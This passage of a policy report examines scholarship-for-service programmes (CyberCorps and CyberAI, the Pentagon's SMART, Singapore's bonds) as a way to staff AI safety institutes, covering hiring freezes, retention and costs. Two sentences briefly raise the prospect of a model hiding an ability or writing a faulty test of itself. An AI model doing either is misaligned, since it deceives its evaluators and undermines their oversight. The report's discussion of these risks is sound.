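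Scholars normally meet employers at a job fair in Washington each January. The 2025 fair drew 946 students, 111 more than the year before, and 72 agency booths, 12 fewer. In August the organisers cancelled the next one. An online fair in September included agencies with no vacancies, and one scheduled for October never took place. In July, OPM had advised scholars to "get creative" in their search and to look at state and local governments, but students said those had few openings too.

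Internships were scarce too. In the summer of 2025, 27 universities gave paid research projects to 76 of their own scholars. The projects continued the students' training, but the students could not meet a future employer or get a security clearance through them.

NSF stopped enrolling new students that autumn. Its records show 64 new scholars in 2025, compared with 477 in 2024. The administration had also proposed cutting the programme's funding by 65%. NSF lifted the pause in January 2026.

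By then more than 200 scholars had organised to seek relief. They mainly feared the 18-month deadline, after which a six-figure scholarship could become debt. In November 2025 OPM promised a "mass deferment" to give graduates more time once the government shutdown ended, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs* (2025). An organiser of the group welcomed the promise but doubted it would help much, because the real obstacle was the lack of jobs.

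CISA then announced internships for 100 scholars in December, and its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, called the programme "a cornerstone" of its recruitment strategy, according to Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025). In April 2026 the agency cancelled the internships because a dispute in Congress had left its parent department without funding for two months. One official apologised to applicants for letting them down for the second year running, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internship hiring amid DHS shutdown* (2026). The agency said it was still hiring CyberCorps graduates for critical posts.

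When a scholarship becomes a loan, students who would have borrowed the same amount for the same degree anyway lose little financially, but those who would otherwise have chosen a cheaper university or kept a job lose much more. One master's student told Defense One that the scholarship would add $150,000 to more than $100,000 of existing debt, and that they had never agreed to borrow the money.

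The contract treats graduates who cannot find a government job much like those who turn government down for better pay. The repayment clause is meant to discourage graduates from choosing better pay elsewhere, but it falls harder on those who cannot find a government job, because they have no higher salary to repay the money from. Scholars suggested waiving repayment for anyone who could not find a post, or offering scholarships only when a job was waiting. Under either change, the government would bear the risk of its own hiring freezes.

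The damage may last longer than the freeze. The student with the $150,000 scholarship said "I don't want to ever work for the government again". Professors recommend students for the programme, and a former White House official thought they might hesitate after seeing earlier students left in debt. In terms of the signing rule, potential applicants would now value government work less and also have to allow for the chance of getting no job.

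### Graduates still without posts

Officials have given three counts of the people waiting for jobs, each on a different basis. In October 2025, NSF recorded 410 graduates who were still looking. On 28 April 2026, OPM said more than 700 scholars were seeking placement, compared with about 600 still at university. On 2 June, OPM director Scott Kupor's *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026) listed 549 CyberCorps candidates whom agencies could hire immediately.

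The fall from 700 to 549 may mean that agencies hired about 150 people in five weeks, or it could reflect different counting, since the April figure may include students looking for internships. In mid-April an OPM official expected to place nearly everyone eligible within a couple of months, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* (2026). The June list suggests that was too optimistic.

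Kupor urged agencies to look through these candidates before advertising new vacancies. But in the same memo he offered them another 1,280 technology candidates, including 431 software engineers recruited through the US Tech Force for posts at grade GS-14, far above entry level. An agency that needs experienced people, as CAISI does, has little reason to start with the CyberCorps list.

Between the start of the programme and October 2025, 170 graduates and 123 people who left without a degree had been placed in repayment, so most of these cases predate the freeze. An OPM spokesperson said in November 2025 that no scholars had been sent to repayment, presumably referring only to those affected by the lack of jobs.

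Without the promised deferment, someone who graduated in May 2025 would have reached the deadline in November 2026. In April 2026 CyberScoop was still describing the deferment as a plan. It would also affect the official placement rate, because NSF leaves out graduates who still have time to find a job. If NSF treats a deferred deadline like the original one, the rate could stay near 95% while hundreds of graduates remain out of work.

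Hiring has since picked up at one agency at least, CISA. It lost about a third of its staff in the administration's first year, and in June 2026 the homeland security secretary promised to refill around 600 of its jobs. By September, CISA had about 250 recruits waiting for security clearances, according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. Some of them may be CyberCorps graduates, but the agency's acting director did not give a breakdown.

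### From CyberCorps to CyberAI

A Senate bill proposed a similar scholarship for AI in 2021, before the hiring freeze, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised NSF to set it up. The act also required NSF to study whether the government needed such a scheme and could run it.

NSF delivered that study to Congress in August 2024. It estimated that at least 10,000 federal employees worked with AI or had AI skills. It also calculated that civilian agencies would need to hire 400 to 600 recent graduates in 2028 if the AI workforce grew by 17.6% in five years, or 1,200 to 1,900 if it doubled.

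The study concluded that demand for people with master's degrees and doctorates would far exceed the number likely to choose federal service, and that a scholarship was needed to close the gap. The government would probably lack experts in AI oversight and safety, among others, according to the study. About half of the federal openings for AI specialists suited new master's graduates and a fifth suited new doctoral graduates, a much higher share than CyberCorps produces.

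These forecasts deserve some caution because even the lower one assumes that the AI workforce will grow, and the data predate the 2025 cuts. An agency that needs AI skills may also lack the money or permission to hire. Job offers to CyberCorps graduates disappeared even though cybersecurity was a recognized shortage field. The evidence that a scholarship would attract students is even weaker. Five of the 11 university representatives the researchers interviewed thought it would be an important incentive.

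The study recommended reusing the rules and staff of CyberCorps, starting with the overlap between AI and cybersecurity and expanding to other kinds of AI work later. NSF followed that advice. In February 2026 it invited applications for a combined programme, the CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service (CyberAI). The main terms are unchanged, but scholars can now fulfil their obligation in AI jobs as well as cybersecurity jobs, according to NSF's *CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service (CyberAI SFS)*. In its *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, OPM tells agencies to use the programme to find early-career staff in both fields.

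NSF announced the first awards on 28 July 2026. They went to 14 universities, including Vanderbilt, Texas A&M and Arizona State, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

### CyberAI skills and CAISSI

CyberAI students learn to use AI for defensive work, such as spotting intrusions, responding to attacks and examining digital evidence. They also learn to make AI systems themselves harder to attack, which is much closer to what an AI institute does.

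Some of the teaching material already exists. CyberCorps has paid for six courses by researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Georgia Tech and the University of Washington. One covers AI alignment, or making systems behave as their developers intend, and another covers resisting deliberate manipulation. NSF has also drawn up a programme of study with the National Security Agency on securing AI systems throughout their working lives.

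A student with that training would suit CAISSI's Agent Security team but would be less prepared to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or to study how a model's abilities change during training. The feasibility study predicted that the programme would broaden in time, but the first awards are all for combinations of AI and cybersecurity.

No public figure shows whether any CyberCorps graduate has joined CAISSI. NSF counts 72 placements in the Commerce Department since 2001, but it does not report CAISSI separately from the rest of the department, which includes the Census Bureau and the National Weather Service. Another 33 graduates did go to a related centre, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which the non-profit MITRE helps to run for CAISSI's parent agency, NIST. Scholars have reported job titles including associate AI security researcher, though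 most are analysts, engineers, IT specialists and interns.

Students who start under the July 2026 awards are unlikely to graduate before 2027, and most will probably finish in 2028 or later. CAISI could then appoint them without a competition. But OPM describes the CyberCorps pool as entry-level, and a ten-week internship at the centre would give them only a small part of the year of experience that its recent job advertisements require.

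## Scholarships tied to one employer in the Pentagon and Singapore

CyberCorps graduates have to find their own government posts. Under the Pentagon's SMART scholarship and Singapore's public-service scholarships, the future employer chooses the student before the state spends anything, and is supposed to have a job ready at the end. This gives the student more certainty, but the employer has to guess years ahead whom it will need.

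### How SMART works

SMART, short for Science, Mathematics, and Research for Transformation, has trained civilian scientists and engineers for the US Defense Department since 2006. The department's rules, *Science, Mathematics, and Research for Transformation Defense Education Program* (2022), give each scholar a "sponsoring facility", the laboratory or office that selected them. The programme office lists qualified applicants, and facilities choose from the list according to the technical staff they expect to need. The Army, Navy and other branches of the department limit how many scholars each facility can take.

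SMART scholarships can link students to specific Pentagon workplaces. *7 UCF Engineering Students Awarded SMART Scholarships* (Miller, 2026) describes an aerospace student who will work at the Army's space and missile defence technical centre, and a master's student in computer engineering who will stay at the Navy data science laboratory where he already works.

The SMART scholarship covers tuition and a stipend of $30,000 to $46,000 a year, according to the University of Arizona's *Science Mathematics and Research Transformation SMART Scholarship*. Awards last one to five years, and anyone funded for more than a year and a half must spend summers as an intern, according to Scholarship America. All scholars visit their facility, and the facility starts their security clearance after the award. A clearance that takes a year therefore causes the facility little delay, because the student is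 still at university.

Graduates owe a year of civilian work at the facility for each year of funding. The facility can appoint them without a competition and make them permanent after two years. It is supposed to employ them for the whole obligation unless they resign or it dismisses them for misconduct. If the department has no suitable post, it can let them serve with an outside public or private employer, as long as this benefits the department.

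Under the Department of Defense's standard service agreement, a scholar who leaves early may have to repay everything promptly. The sponsoring branch decides the exact amount, and a senior official can waive it if collecting it would be unfair or against the national interest. The listed grounds for default do not include the department's failure to find the scholar a post, so a SMART graduate without a job is better protected than a CyberCorps graduate.

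### How many scholars serve

Belanich, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) found in *Outcome Evaluation of SMART Program 2.0* that 96% of the scholars who had started their service and were due to finish by 2022 had done so (1,844 of 1,921). This excludes 276 people who withdrew or were dismissed before starting work. Including them lowers the rate to 84%, which is probably slightly too low, because some of the 276 came from recent classes whose other members were still studying. Both rates are well above the 71% average for the medical schemes in Bärnighausen and Bloom's review.

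Computing scholars were among the most likely to leave. About 7.5% quit or lost their jobs during their service, compared with none of the 149 civil engineers. Belanich and colleagues suggest that much higher private-sector salaries explain the difference. More than 10% of computer science scholars failed to finish their degrees. Scholars with doctorates left during service more often than those with bachelor's or master's degrees, perhaps because they owed more years.

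Over time, scholars became less likely to leave during their service. The evaluators heard that the department could not reclaim money from leavers in the early years but later began to do so. But the programme office also got better at matching scholars to facilities and pressed facilities to pay them properly, so it is unclear how much the threat of repayment contributed.

SMART's 2025 class had more than 600 scholars, 24% of them studying for doctorates, according to the SMART Scholarship Program's *SMART Scholarship-for-Service Program Builds the DoD STEM Workforce* (2025). That is about 145 future PhDs in one class, whereas CyberCorps produces about a dozen a year. However, SMART's doctoral students are spread across more than 20 disciplines, from oceanography to nuclear engineering. Roughly 850 of the 4,268 scholarships awarded by 2022, about a fifth, were in computer science. Most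 of the computing scholars who had graduated had bachelor's degrees.

### How many stay afterwards

Of the scholars who had completed their service, 72% still worked for the department in early 2022. Even in the classes that entered the programme between 2006 and 2009, 62% to 68% of each class's hires were still there. These figures include scholars working anywhere in the department, which has about 950,000 civilian employees, so a scholar counted as retained may have left the laboratory that hired them.

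The table shows retention in the department for different groups. It includes people still under obligation, who had a financial reason to stay.

| Scholars who had started their service | Still in the department in early 2022 |
|---|---|
| Recruited from outside | 75% |
| Already employees when they applied | 85% |
| Hired on the General Schedule, at the expected grade | 59% |
| Hired on the General Schedule, above the expected grade | 71% |
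| Hired on other pay systems | 81% |

Timing explains part of the difference in retention between pay systems. Only 6% of scholars hired from the 2018–2021 classes were on the General Schedule, and those classes had barely had time to leave. Scholars on the other systems, which give defence laboratories more freedom over pay, therefore include a larger share of recent recruits. Still, they mostly stayed longer than General Schedule staff from the same years, and those who started above the expected grade stayed longer than those who started at it. Managers may have offered higher grades to the people they most wanted to keep, so this is only moderate evidence that better pay retained them.

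Two evaluations compared SMART scholars with other defence scientists and engineers and reached different answers. The more convincing one, from 2018, matched individual scholars with very similar employees whom the same organisations had hired at the same time, and found that the scholars were less likely to stay. In 2023 Belanich and colleagues found that scholars were equally or slightly more likely to stay, but they could not repeat the matching because they lacked access to the data. Instead, they checked how many people hired between 2016 and 2021 were still there in early 2022. Many of the scholars hired in the later years still owed service, while their colleagues could leave freely.

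Scholars had started on lower salaries than comparable colleagues, and some who left complained that their grade was too low for their degree. A facility may be tempted to underpay scholars because they cannot easily leave, but low pay gives them a reason to go as soon as their obligation ends. The programme office told facilities to stop hiring scholars below the standard grade, and the 2023 evaluation found no such hires in the most recent classes.

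The 2018 evaluation was more favourable for existing employees. The Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit that carried out both evaluations, found that those who received scholarships were more likely to stay than comparable staff who did not. But engineers who agree to several more years at a laboratory probably already wanted to stay.

The Institute for Defense Analyses found in its first evaluation of SMART that the programme did bring in some people who might not otherwise have considered the department. A separate Pentagon fellowship pays for doctorates in fields the department needs but does not require recipients to work there. About half of those with doctorates in naval architecture and ocean engineering did so anyway, compared with fewer than 10% in chemistry, according to Belanich and colleagues. An obligation may therefore change more careers in chemistry, where graduates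 have plenty of other employers, than in naval architecture. However, the two programmes attract different students, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the obligation.

### The hiring freeze reaches SMART

On 28 February 2025 the defence secretary froze civilian hiring. From 2 March, nobody could start a new job without an exemption, according to the Department of Defense's *Immediate Civilian Hiring Freeze for Alignment with National Defense Priorities* (2025).

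The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which monitors nuclear treaties, had to postpone the start dates of some scholars it had promised jobs and worried about losing them to companies, according to Romano's *SMART Scholars 'get schooled' on AFTAC*. Its managers still described employment after graduation as guaranteed. The center is one of more than 150 sponsoring facilities, and its delays do not show how many scholars waited elsewhere or gave up.

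The freeze also affected the Pentagon's Cyber Service Academy, a separate scholarship for cybersecurity students. *Letter to SecDef re Cyber Service Academy* (2025), from Senator Gillibrand's office, said that in May 2025 the students could not get permanent jobs in the department, and asked for an exemption. The office said the department was budgeting more than $100,000 a year for each scholarship, and the letter's signatories feared that most graduates would go to industry.

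A named sponsor helps in a hiring freeze because somebody at the laboratory knows the student and wants them to start, but the laboratory's managers cannot override a department-wide order. SMART mainly protects scholars by not putting them in debt while they wait, though a graduate with rent to pay may still need another job.

### Singapore's bonds

Singapore calls a service obligation a bond. Its ministries and statutory boards (public agencies with their own staff) awarded 4,500 scholarships between 2014 and 2023, according to *Termination of scholarship bonds by Government scholarship recipients* (Chan, 2025), a parliamentary reply by the minister in charge of the public service.

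The bond is longer than most degrees, and its length depends on where the student studies. BrightSparks (2025), a scholarship directory, lists a military scholarship that requires six years of service after study in an English-speaking country, five after another foreign country, and four after Singapore. It also lists a civilian scholarship for government information officers that carries a six-year bond after study in countries such as Britain and the United States. A student who leaves at 19 for a four-year American degree would be 29 when the bond ended.

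Military scholars at local universities receive tuition, allowances and a full salary with bonuses while they study, and can get funding for a master's degree. The agencies behind both scholarships look for leadership qualities as well as good grades, because they are choosing people for a career and not just a first posting.

Agencies also use bonds to recruit technical staff. According to *STEM scholarships statistics* (Teo, 2016), the Public Service Commission, the research agency A*STAR and the Defence Science and Technology Agency together awarded 511 scholarships for overseas science and technology degrees between 2007 and 2012. Other bodies, including the water and land transport agencies, offered about 200 a year for technical degrees at home and abroad.

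Few scholars break their bonds. Chan reported that in an average year 10 did so during their studies and 14 during their service. With about 450 new scholarships a year, this implies about 5% of scholars eventually leave early, or somewhat more if the number of scholarships has been growing.

The figure for technical scholars looks similar but covers less time. By March 2016, 24 of Teo's 511 scholars (4.7%) had left early. But someone who won a scholarship in 2007, took a four-year degree and owed six years of service would not have finished until 2017. Most of the 511 still had time to leave early, and the figure does not measure how many stayed after their bond ended.

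### What a broken bond costs

Singapore's scholars who leave early must repay the value of the scholarship, less a reduction for years served. Suppose a scholarship is worth $240,000, the bond is six years, and the reduction is proportional. A scholar who leaves after four years owes $80,000, so she gains by leaving if serving the last two years would cost her more than $40,000 a year. If she had to repay the full $240,000, as a SMART scholar might, she would gain only if serving cost her more than $120,000 a year.

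People who win competitive scholarships to foreign universities probably often get good offers from companies. If only one in 20 leaves under a contract like this, either government jobs are attractive enough to compete with those offers, or scholars have reasons beyond the repayment to honor the contract. The official counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

A bond is hard to enforce against someone who goes abroad and refuses to pay. *Scholarship Bonds 2005* (2005), from Singapore's Ministry of Health, reports that scholars who had absconded owed S$1.5 million in 2005, and that most of them were nurses recruited from China.

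### Breach of duty or priced option

Singaporean officials have treated default as a moral failing as well as a debt. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2019) reported that about 4% of international students had defaulted on the bonds attached to their tuition grants. The ministry had recovered money from only a few of them, and it told parliament: "It is not just a matter of money, but also honour and trust." This remark was about people who did not serve and, in many cases, did not pay. They are easier to condemn than people who leave and repay what they owe.

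The opposing view is that a bond with a stated price gives the scholar a choice between working and paying. The agency set the price, so a scholar who pays has kept the agreement. If the scholar is more useful in another job and the agency can use the money to train someone else, everyone may be better off. The Japanese court that struck down Yamanashi's penalty took a similar view of the loss.

That argument holds only if the price covers what the agency loses. Repayment returns the tuition, but not the four years the agency spent waiting for a graduate. The agency may also have rejected an applicant who would have stayed, since SMART offered scholarships to only 22% of applicants between 2020 and 2022. A higher price could cover these losses, but only up to the amount that courts would enforce and students would accept.

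Supporters of the duty view can also argue that many scholars win their places partly by convincing a panel that they want to serve, so someone who always planned to buy their way out has misled the panel, however much they pay later. This argument is much weaker against a 27-year-old whose interests have changed since they signed at 18. A strict duty to stay would hold them to a decision they made before they knew the job, while letting scholars buy their way out favours those whose parents or new employers can pay.

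The duty also has to apply to the employer. A laboratory that selects a student, takes up several years of their career and then cannot hire them has broken its side of the agreement. SMART's rules spare that student a debt but do not compensate them for lost earnings. An agency that wants scholars to treat the contract as a promise would have a stronger case if it paid them from the agreed start date.

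### Singapore's AI testing staff

In 2024 Singapore designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. Published figures on scholarship bonds do not record which scholars test AI models, so they cannot show whether the centre or any ministry relies on bonded staff for this testing.

Singapore's main source of research scientists is its university doctoral programs, which mostly don't tie graduates to an employer. The universities have about 6,000 doctoral students in science and technology, and the government funds about 90% of them, according to the Ministry of Education's *Breakdown of PhD Scholars in Science Disciplines by Citizenship* (2026). They meet their service obligation by teaching and supervising research during the doctorate, so a new PhD in machine learning can go straight to an AI company without breaking a bond. About two-thirds of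 these students are neither citizens nor permanent residents, so many may also leave the country.

### Forecasting needs years ahead

A sponsoring employer can fit a student's training to a particular job. It sees students at work during the summer, suggests courses and a thesis topic, and can find out early if they dislike the place. Most SMART graduates took jobs closely related to their field of study. The programme also seems to have got better at choosing people whom the location suits. In its first classes, scholars who later left had studied a median of 649 miles from their facility, compared with 424 for those who stayed. In later classes, both groups had studied much closer.

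The employer also has to forecast its needs, because SMART's scholars typically start work about two years after the department pays for them, and those on long doctoral awards take longer. The budget may change in the meantime. When SMART's budget fell by 10% in 2012, new hires in 2014 fell by nearly 40%, because the programme still had to pay for students it had already accepted and so cut new awards.

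A small facility is less able to absorb a poor match between a student and a job. Between 2006 and 2016, SMART awarded 2,021 scholarships across 169 facilities, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, or about one a year for each facility. An employer that sponsors 50 students can tolerate ten with the wrong skills, but if it sponsors only one, the project that student was meant for may have ended by the time they graduate. The 2018 evaluators advised the Pentagon to analyse its demand for staff and match scholarships to it more closely.

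Singapore's agencies commit for even longer, since a four-year degree and a six-year bond together last a decade. They can partly manage the risk by choosing people for a broad career and moving them between jobs. This works better for administrators and general engineers than for specialists, whose value depends on a skill that may go out of date.

An employer doesn't have to forecast as far ahead if it sponsors students in their last year or two, or pays for its own staff to study. SMART does both, and existing employees are about three and a half times as likely as outsiders to win an award. The laboratory already knows what these employees can do. Sponsoring them gives it their new skills and perhaps a few extra years of their work, but no additional staff.

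## Applying a service obligation to an AI institute

An AI safety institute could offer a service obligation to bachelor's and master's students, doctoral students or experienced researchers. Younger recruits have weaker outside job offers, but they need years of preparation for most of the jobs institutes advertise. The table compares these three groups in the United States.

| | Bachelor's and master's students | Doctoral students | Experienced researchers |
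|---|---|---|---|
| Need for money | Usually pay tuition | Usually receive a stipend | Already well paid |
| On temporary visas | 25–40% of science and engineering master's graduates | 61% of computing graduates | Most AI company staff are foreign nationals, by one account |
| Usual next employer | Companies | Companies or universities | Companies |
| Wait before useful work | Two to four years | One to three years | Under a year |
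| Fit with CAISSI's technical posts | Poor without experience | Good if they have built or tested models | Good |

### Whom an institute could recruit

Bachelor's and master's students gain the most from a scholarship, but the institute has to wait for them. Michigan Tech won one of the first CyberAI grants, which runs until July 2029, and planned to start recruiting scholars in autumn 2026 (Michigan Tech, 2026). A scholar who graduates in summer 2029 would still need a year of specialised experience for the technical posts that CAISI has advertised, so they would start there in 2030.

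The training is also fairly basic. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service* requires scholars on AI-focused programmes to take at least four AI courses and two in cybersecurity. That could prepare someone to maintain testing software, but probably not to judge whether a model is hiding an ability. Some master's degrees go further. In its feasibility study, NSF found that half of the citizens and permanent residents with AI-related master's degrees had studied data science, which teaches students to apply machine learning. Graduates of dedicated AI programmes were better prepared to build new tools.

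Doctoral students suit research posts better, but most of them cannot work for CAISI. People on temporary visas earned 61% of American computing doctorates in 2024, according to *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, a report from the federal science statistics centre (NCSES). Citizens and permanent residents earned 1,103, and permanent residents are also normally ineligible for competitive federal jobs. Of the visa holders who had a job or research post arranged, 90% expected to stay in the country, so American AI companies can hire people whom CAISI cannot.

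The same problem affects master's graduates, though less severely. Visa holders earned 25% to 40% of science and engineering master's degrees between 2012 and 2021, according to ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand* (2025). ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wants these graduates to get permanent residence faster. That would help companies more than CAISI, because permanent residents usually wait five years before they can become citizens. UK AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical work, so it has a much larger pool of candidates.

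Few computing PhDs take government jobs. The Computing Research Association, which surveys university departments, identified the first jobs of 1,515 people who earned computing doctorates at American universities in 2025. Companies hired 62% of them, universities 32% and governments 3% (44 people). The association had no job information for another 578.

The 488 who joined universities may be the best candidates for an institute. They have accepted jobs that usually pay much less than AI companies, so a government salary would be close to what they earn and may be higher. If about 39% of them are citizens or permanent residents, as among computing doctorates generally, that is roughly 190 people a year. CAISSI could fill five posts by recruiting one in 38 of them, though many will have studied something other than AI.

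Experienced researchers could do the work soonest, but a service obligation offers them little. They don't need help with tuition, and many have had years on a high salary to pay off any loans. An institute could pay for their time more directly with a higher salary or a bonus.

### Little debt to repay

Loan repayment attracts only people who have loans. In 2024, 80% of new computing PhDs had no education debt from any stage of their studies, compared with 49% in health sciences and 41% in psychology. The table uses figures from NCSES's *Education-related debt of research doctorate recipients, by broad field of doctorate*.

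| Total education debt | Computing PhDs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,812 | 80.4% |
| Up to $30,000 | 245 | 10.9% |
| $30,001–$60,000 | 69 | 3.1% |
| Over $60,000 | 128 | 5.7% |

A federal agency can repay up to $60,000 of an employee's student loans, but only the 128 people in the last row owed more than that. Debt is low mainly because universities support their doctoral students. More than half of those in computing live mainly on research assistantships, which usually also cover tuition.

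These figures include foreign students, who have less access to American loans, so they could understate the debts of people CAISSI can hire. The difference seems small. According to NCSES's *U.S. citizen and permanent resident research doctorate recipients with graduate education-related debt*, 9.7% of citizens and permanent residents with new computing doctorates owed more than $30,000 from graduate study. The figure for all computing PhDs was about 6%. So fewer than 90 of the new PhDs CAISSI might hire each year had graduate debts that large.

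Loan repayment may still attract some master's graduates, but an institute would do better to offer PhDs cash, because 80% of them have no debt.

### Licences and buyouts

A service obligation could be weaker in AI than in medicine, partly because nobody needs a licence to work on AI. A student can leave a degree halfway through for a job at an AI company, and the government has no licence to suspend if the student defaults. AI also has no residency system to control how many people enter the field or which specialties they choose.

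A service obligation can work without a professional licence or residency. A medical licence lets doctors work for almost any hospital, so it doesn't keep them in a rural clinic. CyberCorps and the Pentagon's SMART scholarship recruit people whose work mostly requires no licence, and both have done better than the average medical scheme at getting scholars to serve. Without a residency, graduates can also start work immediately. But a residency tests whether a doctor can do the job, and an AI institute would have to assess its recruits itself.

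The second difference, that a company can pay the scholar's buyout, is more serious. Suppose a CyberAI scholar owes $150,000. If the new employer covers the debt with a signing bonus taxed at 35%, the bonus has to be about $231,000. Hedge funds pay some new PhDs more than $1 million a year, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). For such a fund, the buyout would add less than a quarter to the cost of employing the scholar in the first year.

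A hospital could buy out a doctor's obligation in the same way, but it would seldom gain as much from one recruit. Most technology companies would not buy out an ordinary programmer, because they can hire one who has no service obligation, but they would pay for the few graduates whose work stood out. The institute could therefore lose its best scholars while its completion rate remained high.

Tripling the repayment, as the National Health Service Corps does for its scholars, would raise the company's bill to about $690,000. That would prevent some buyouts but also discourage students from applying. The institute still wouldn't get the money to train a replacement, because under the CyberAI rules universities collect the repayments, keep up to 5% for their costs, and pass the rest to the Treasury.

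A large debt also makes it harder for a tester to resist a manager's pressure to soften a finding. An ordinary employee can resign, but a scholar who owes $150,000 must first find the money or an employer who will pay it, and the employers most likely to pay are the companies whose models the institute tests. An institute that imposes a service obligation should let staff who leave over such a dispute finish their service at another public body.

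### What 100 scholarships would buy

Michigan Tech's grant pays $1.9 million for 11 scholarships of two years each. That is about $173,000 per scholar, or $86,000 for each year of service owed. For a graduate student, the stipend and professional allowance make up half of the $173,000. Most of the rest covers tuition, and up to $24,000 can go to the university's staff and other running costs.

Suppose a government funds 100 such scholarships for $17.3 million, and each scholar owes two years at an AI institute. CAISSI could not take on 100 graduates at once, but the proportions would be the same for ten.

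The low case below assumes that 90% graduate, roughly the rate among SMART's computer science scholars, and that the institute hires 70% of the graduates because of a partial hiring freeze. It also assumes that 71% of those hired complete their service, the pooled rate in the medical review. The high case uses graduation and placement rates close to the best figures from CyberCorps, and a completion rate close to the best figures from SMART's computing scholars. Both cases assume that anyone who leaves early serves one year. The retention assumptions are the least certain, because nobody has good figures for retention at an AI institute.

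| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Start the scholarship | 100 | 100 |
| Graduate | 90 | 97 |
| Start work at the institute | 63 | 92 |
| Complete two years | 45 | 86 |
| Stay afterwards | 15, for two more years | 60, for three more years |
| Years served under obligation | 108 | 178 |
| All years served | 138 | 358 |
| Scholarship cost per obligated year served | $160,000 | $97,000 |
| Scholarship cost per year, counting later years | $125,000 | $48,000 |

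Repayments would reduce the cost to taxpayers. In the low case, the scholars who never served or left early might owe up to $6.9 million. But 27 of them graduated and never started at the institute, and in a hiring freeze many of those 27 would owe money because the institute had no job for them.

Some of the scholars would have joined the institute without a scholarship. If half of them would have, the cost per additional year of work doubles, to about $250,000 in the low case and $97,000 in the high case.

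The institute also has to pay salaries. If each scholar earns $85,000, close to the CyberCorps average, and benefits add 30%, the full cost per year of work is $236,000 in the low case and $159,000 in the high case. An experienced engineer earning $195,200, the top of the main federal pay scale in 2025, would cost $254,000 with the same benefits. In the low case, a new graduate therefore costs almost as much per year of work as an experienced engineer, if the institute can find an engineer who accepts that salary.

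The government could instead add the scholarship money to salaries. In the low case, $17.3 million spread over the same 138 staff-years would raise junior pay by $125,000 a year, to $210,000. In the high case, the raise would be $48,000, to $133,000. CAISSI could not pay a junior employee $210,000 under the normal rules, but UK AISI has more freedom because it sets its own technical allowances.

A raise wastes less money because the institute pays only for years that people work and does not have to guess in 2026 which students will be useful in 2029. However, a scholarship does not count towards federal pay limits, and the institute can offer it to new recruits without giving every other junior employee the same raise. A scholarship could also appeal more than higher pay later to students who dislike debt, as the lottery at New York University's law school suggested.

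### Whether applicants are the shortage

Recent American programmes have attracted far more applicants for technical posts than they can take. By March 2026, the US Tech Force had just under 10,000 applications for about 1,000 places, or about ten for each place, according to Federal News Network (2026). The number of people who had expressed interest was 35,000, more than three times the number of applications.

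NobleReach, a non-profit that places young technologists in public service, received 250 applications for the 20 spots in its first cohort. The next two cohorts drew 1,300 and 3,000 applications, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*.

Even very low pay did not deter people from applying for the one-year cyber apprenticeship that the Pentagon opened in 2026. The programme values aptitude over academic credentials and pays $22,584, according to DefenseScoop. The department did not disclose the number of places. A preview drew more than 70,000 enquiries (DoD CIO, 2026), and the Pentagon stopped taking applications early after receiving more than 15,000 (Graham, 2026).

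Many of these applicants are beginners, and few could design a test for a frontier model. But a scholarship for bachelor's students would also recruit beginners, and the government already has more of them than it can hire. More than 500 CyberCorps graduates were still available to agencies in June 2026.

Agencies lose some experienced applicants by hiring slowly, because many candidates take another job while they wait. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, told a conference in November 2026 that about 11,000 technologists had expressed interest in government work through her organisation. She disputed that pay alone keeps them out, and suggested that agencies test whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. Faster hiring could bring in some of these people within a year, for much less money than training new ones.

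The entry-level job market also makes a scholarship less necessary. Cengage Group's *Computer Science Grads Facing a Lack of Entry-Level Jobs* (2025) quotes Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing 6.1% unemployment among recent computer science graduates, compared with 4.8% for graduates in general. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that computing bachelor's degrees rose by 12% in a year to 45,932. A government that offers graduates a secure job at $85,000 may not need to pay for their degrees as well.

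This could change before today's students graduate. The Computing Research Association reports that new computer science enrolments fell in 2025 by 13% for bachelor's degrees, 10% for master's degrees and 15% for doctorates. Computer science's share of American course enrolments also fell in 2025–26, for the first time in about two decades, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. A scholarship scheme that starts now would produce graduates around 2029, when there may be fewer computer science graduates to hire.

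Institutes may also need fewer new graduates. AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. Under supervision, they can do much of the work an institute might once have given a new graduate, such as building the software that runs a test or adapting an existing benchmark. The institute still needs people who can decide what to test and notice when a result is wrong, but new graduates are seldom ready to do that.

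An institute has its own reasons to keep training juniors. The best coding agents come from the companies it tests, and someone has to check that a model has not written a faulty test of itself. If companies hire fewer beginners because agents can do their work, there will be fewer experienced engineers to recruit in ten years. These reasons justify hiring a few promising people and supervising them closely, but not paying for hundreds of degrees.

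CAISSI is mainly short of experienced people it is allowed to hire, and of the money and procedures to hire them quickly. A scholarship for bachelor's students addresses none of these shortages. Three other designs might do better.

### Doctoral funding with a reserved post

An institute could choose doctoral students two years before they finish, supplement their stipends and hold a post for each of them. Universities already pay for tuition and basic living costs, so the award can be small. Adding $40,000 a year to a typical stipend of about $40,000 would double a student's income. Two years of supplements would cost $80,000 per student, in return for two years of service. That is $40,000 per year of service owed, less than half the cost of the CyberAI scholarships.

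For that money, the institute gets a recruit whose research it has already seen, and it can shape the recruit's training as a student, as SMART's laboratories do. It also makes its offer before most companies do, to people who might otherwise stay at a university for a modest salary. CyberAI already accepts doctoral students, but it does not reserve a post for them.

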